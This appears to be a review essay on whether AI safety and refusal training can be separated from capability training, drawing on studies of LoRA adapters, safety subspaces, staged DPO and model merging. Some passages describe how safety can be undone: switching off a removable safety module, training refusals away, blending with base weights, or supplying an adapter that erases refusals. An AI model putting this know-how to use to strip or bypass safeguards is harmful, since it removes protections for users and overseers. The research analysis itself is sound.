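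Only 13 of the training examples showed the model refusing a toxic or malicious request. After training, it responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the malice was implicit. The few examples seem to have been better at teaching the model how to refuse than when to refuse.

The hypothesis does not define "knowledge" or "format", so researchers who later tested it had to supply their own definitions. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its output layer alone. Such changes were enough for safety and removing toxic language, but not for school mathematics or TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. This fits the case for separation fairly well, since refusal turned out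 to be shallower than reasoning.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason why superficial knowledge should sit in the output layer. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on T using θ

The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of an adapter. The hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so the results are upper limits.

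Some of these programs were tiny. One of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the base models had scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without help. Gaining the last few points could take a much larger program, and one 3B model needed about 6 GB to reach its best score. After ordinary post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores, although the post-training data had included the training sets for these tests.

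The result supports the superficial alignment hypothesis but weakens the case for separating behaviour training from capability training, because mathematics also needed few bits. The study did not test safety. It measured program length in bits, not which directions in weight space changed. A program that stores a few training examples and trains the model on them can be very short and still change every weight matrix at full rank.

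*Represented but misread* (2026) casts doubt on the "format" half of the hypothesis. It found that post-training changed how models use a text when answering a question about it, partly through weights in the early layers. This change affected the quality of the models' judgments and not just their wording.

### Drawing out an ability or adding one

Reinforcement learning on mathematics can work at rank 1 or with 13 trained parameters, so a large gain in ability does not require a large change to the weights. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a rank-32 adapter on the attention layers, trained on 100 problems, matched the accuracy of models that had gone through full reinforcement learning, across four pairs of models and two mathematics tests. The adapter learned from the finished models, so the experiment shows that the improvement fits in a small adapter, but not how easily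 training could have found it without them. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer trained parameters to get close to their best score.

Separating abilities that training draws out from those it has to add is more useful than separating behaviour from capability. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes measuring two things before training. The first is how often the model already produces a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. The second is how reliably the model carries out each step of a solution when given that step alone.

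| Complete solutions | Single steps | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Common enough to sample | Reliable | Make good answers more likely |
| Very rare | Reliable | Teach the model to combine the steps |
| Very rare | Unreliable | Teach the missing steps first |

In experiments on three small models, some could do every step of a problem but did not improve, because they never produced a full solution during training and so never earned a reward. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 32 samples contains a success only about 3 per cent of the time. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) similarly reports that a model learns a new action only after its training has included enough groups of attempts in which that action won.

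Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it can, by improving individual steps until the model can complete chains of them that the base model could not. If a solution has five independent steps, raising the success rate of each from 50 to 90 per cent raises the success rate of the whole from 3 to 59 per cent. Whether to call that a new skill is partly a matter of taste.

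None of these studies measured how large an adapter each kind of learning needs. The best evidence that adding knowledge requires a high-rank update is still the raw-text training by Biderman and colleagues, where LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning even at rank 256.

The division between behaviour and capability also applies to safety. Declining an openly harmful request mostly uses abilities a pretrained model already has. Recognising the harmful purpose behind a polite request takes skill, and the *LIMA* model's failures on implicit malice suggest that training on a few refusals does not teach it.

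### Does a small update leave other abilities alone?

Mou and colleagues compared their safety adapter for Llama-3.1-8B with adapters trained on 4,000 finance or 4,000 coding examples. The safety adapter did the least harm to general performance and overlapped least with the main directions of the original weights. Refusal may therefore be unusually easy to add without disturbing the rest of the model. On Mistral-7B, however, the safety adapter lowered the MMLU score from 56.8 to 53.4 while cutting the success rate of attacks from 56.7 to 7.2 per cent.

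The loss of capability was larger when Krishna and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a chat model with no explicit safety training, with LoRA and DPO. Its score on a test of harmful answers fell from 0.58 to 0.04, but its MMLU score fell from 51.2 to 46.0 and its conversation score from 7.07 to 6.37. The training pairs covered helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so refusal training may not have caused all of the loss.

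The clearest counterexample comes from a study unrelated to safety, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, November 2026), which measured how preference training affected three structured tasks. The rank-8 adapter covered only the attention matrices in 8 of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B and had 0.034 per cent as many weights as the model. In most of the 549 training pairs, the preferred response was a long, detailed answer about company filings and the rejected one was a shortened version without the figures. In the rest, the correct software tool was preferred to a wrong one. The loss combined a form of DPO that uses average log-probability per token with a supervised term that keeps the preferred answers likely.

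| Task | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a filing | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Write a tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Sort a query into one of five types | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

These are averages over eight seeds, six of which Yuan ran after fixing the analysis plan. The plan counted an ability as preserved if the loss was clearly within 5 points. Extraction passed, tool calls narrowly failed, and sorting failed with every seed, ending between 48.8 and 76.9 per cent. Sorting had lost about 9 points by step 20 of 180. Later, the models began to give labels that were not among the five. These errors peaked at 19.6 per cent of answers and then fell to 10.6, while wrong but valid labels kept increasing.

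Yuan suggests that sorting declined most because its one-label answers were least like the long answers in the training data, but three tasks are too few to confirm this. The experiment shows that a very small, low-rank update can ruin an ability, and that averaging the three tasks would have hidden how much the damage differed between them. It doesn't show that LoRA was worse than the alternatives, because it included neither full fine-tuning nor a lower learning rate.

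### Is there a separate safety part to find?

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched the weights of five Llama and Qwen models for directions that affect only safety. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the main singular directions of the difference. They then trained the safety-trained model further, on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update along those directions.

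The directions seem to be ones where any change has a strong effect, rather than ones specific to safety. Safety-specific directions should have mattered more for the harmful update, but the mathematics and harmful updates had about the same share of their size along these directions. In both cases, that part of the update had more effect than an equally large part along random directions, improving mathematics more for the mathematics update and making the model more harmful for the harmful one.

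The researchers also trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update along the main safety directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing these directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, and it reduced harmfulness no faster.

This is compatible with the success of rank-one refusal adapters, because a developer can teach refusal with a small update even if the model has no distinct place where safety is stored. But it weakens the case that a developer could train everything together and afterwards isolate the safety part by its directions. It also counts against treating the low overlap that Mou and colleagues measured as proof of a safety subspace. They compared a safety update with the original weights, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues compared safety updates with other updates,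 which tests more directly whether the directions are specific to safety.

### A part that developers can remove, and so can others

Krishna and colleagues give the most developed version of removable safety. Their modules are side networks that read the model's internal states, not LoRA adapters merged into its matrices. If z_base holds the original model's token scores and z_safe those of the safety module, the combined model samples from

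softmax( λ·z_base + (1 − λ)·z_safe )

Suppose an answer can begin with either "Sure" or "Sorry". The original model scores "Sure" 3 points higher than "Sorry", and the safety module scores it 5 points lower than "Sorry". The combined model starts with "Sure" 95 per cent of the time when λ = 1, 27 per cent when λ = 0.5, and less than 1 per cent when λ = 0.

A second module can classify each request and turn the safety module on only for those that look unsafe. In one version, the safety module was a copy of the model's last two layers, trained with LoRA. It kept the conversation score at 7.07 and MMLU at 50.2, with a harm score of 0.11. Ordinary LoRA made the model safer but reduced its ability more. But when the classifier misses a harmful request, a model with no safety training answers it.

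Separate weights also make auditing easier, because a tester can run the same prompts with and without the safety module and attribute any difference to it. But anyone who controls the software can turn the module off by setting λ to 1 or not loading the adapter. Merging the adapter into the base weights removes that option, although anyone who holds the weights can still train the refusals away.

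Even full post-training can be partly reversed if the base model is public. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended the weights of two instruction-tuned models with those of their base models. Scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the base models' level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. A blend may keep the ability to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones less often than the instruction-tuned model. The paper therefore does not establish its claim that a blend is at least as safe as the public base model and so adds no new risk.

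### When one training stage follows another

Later training can weaken earlier behaviour training. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes a common case in which a developer adds a LoRA adapter trained on a specialist subject, and the combined model no longer refuses harmful requests. The adapter's supplier may have caused this through carelessness or on purpose. One remedy is to mix refusals into the specialist data. The paper's method instead repairs the finished adapter's weights, and applying it requires neither the refusals nor the specialist data.

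In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (June 2026), Bhandari, Fay and colleagues studied what happens when one DPO stage follows another. They trained a rank-32 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one objective, then continued training it for a second, using four pairs of objectives, each in both orders. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs on which the model favours the better answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50 per cent means no overall change.

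| Data | Order of training | First objective, after stage 1 | First objective, after stage 2 | Second objective, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 95.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 59.8% |
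| | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 83.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| | Honesty, then instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 87.9% |

On HH-RLHF, training for harmlessness first gave slightly better final results on both objectives, but the experiment used one seed, so the differences could be noise. The choice of objectives mattered more than their order. In the PKU data, where harmlessness is much easier to learn, later helpfulness training did not reduce it. In UltraFeedback, where the objectives were instruction-following and honesty, training on each improved the other. Training on instruction-following alone brought honesty to 84.3 per cent, so the two are hardly separate objectives on this data.

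Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the second stage directly opposes the first. The gradients for the two objectives were almost perpendicular, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. The adapter's change during stage 2 was also almost perpendicular to the adapter that stage 1 had produced. They conclude that direct conflict is probably not the main cause of the losses.

The comparison with the stage 1 adapter provides almost no evidence. With the usual initialization, the random starting values of A alone would give this adapter a length of about 48.9. The reported lengths after stage 1 are 48.8 to 49.4, so the second stage was perpendicular mostly to those random values. The gradient comparison provides stronger evidence, but near the end of a stage the gradient for the learned objective may be largely batch noise, which is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction.

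The study scored fixed answers rather than text the models generated. It also trained both objectives in one adapter, and none of its stages taught a substantially new skill. A more direct test of the separation argument would train a behaviour first, then compare training a capability in the same adapter with training it in a second one.

### Mixing, slower training and merging

The most common alternative is to train on safety and general data together. In full fine-tuning tests by Mou and colleagues, this always involved a trade-off between safety and ability. With 4,000 safety examples, raising the number of general examples from 4,000 to 20,000 preserved more of the model's ability but made it less safe. The choice of general data also mattered. Adding the *LIMA* examples produced the safest models and the largest loss of ability, while adding the OpenOrca dataset produced the least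 safe models and the smallest loss.

After full fine-tuning on mixed data, 29.4 per cent of attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded and the model scored 55.5 on MMLU. The LoRA model, trained on safety data alone, was much safer but scored 2.1 points lower on MMLU. Mou and colleagues did not train a LoRA model on mixed data, so the two models differ in both their training data and their trainable weights. The comparison therefore cannot show that separating the data helps by itself. LoRA on mixed data might do better than either.

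Lowering the learning rate or stopping training earlier is simpler still. Both reduced forgetting in the experiments and models discussed earlier, and neither requires a second set of weights. A comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal safety, with the learning rate and stopping point tuned for both, is missing.

Merging offers a way to train separately and still release one model. If Δ₁ is a capability update and Δ₂ a safety update, both trained from the same weights W₀, a developer can choose two coefficients and use

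W = W₀ + c₁Δ₁ + c₂Δ₂

Averaging the two finished models sets both coefficients to ½, which halves each update and may leave refusal too weak. Setting both to 1 keeps the updates at full strength, but neither was trained with the other present. Their effects add up within a single matrix but not across many layers, because each update changes the inputs that the other receives in later layers. Merging several adapters one after another can also accumulate intruder dimensions.

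*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) compares data mixing with seven ways of merging separately trained models, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Its tests include one for needless refusals.

### What developers report

Published practice gives the separation argument little support. Mou and colleagues describe mixed data as the mainstream approach to safety training. They say the developers of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 collected attack prompts with safe answers and used them in supervised fine-tuning. This describes the data and the loss, but not whether the developers changed every weight or trained an adapter.

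In model reports from 2025 and 2026, no leading developer seems to describe doing safety training in a separate LoRA adapter. Developers may do this without publishing it, as they often leave out such details. The work by Krishna and colleagues comes from Apple, but it is an experiment on open models, not an account of how Apple trains its products.
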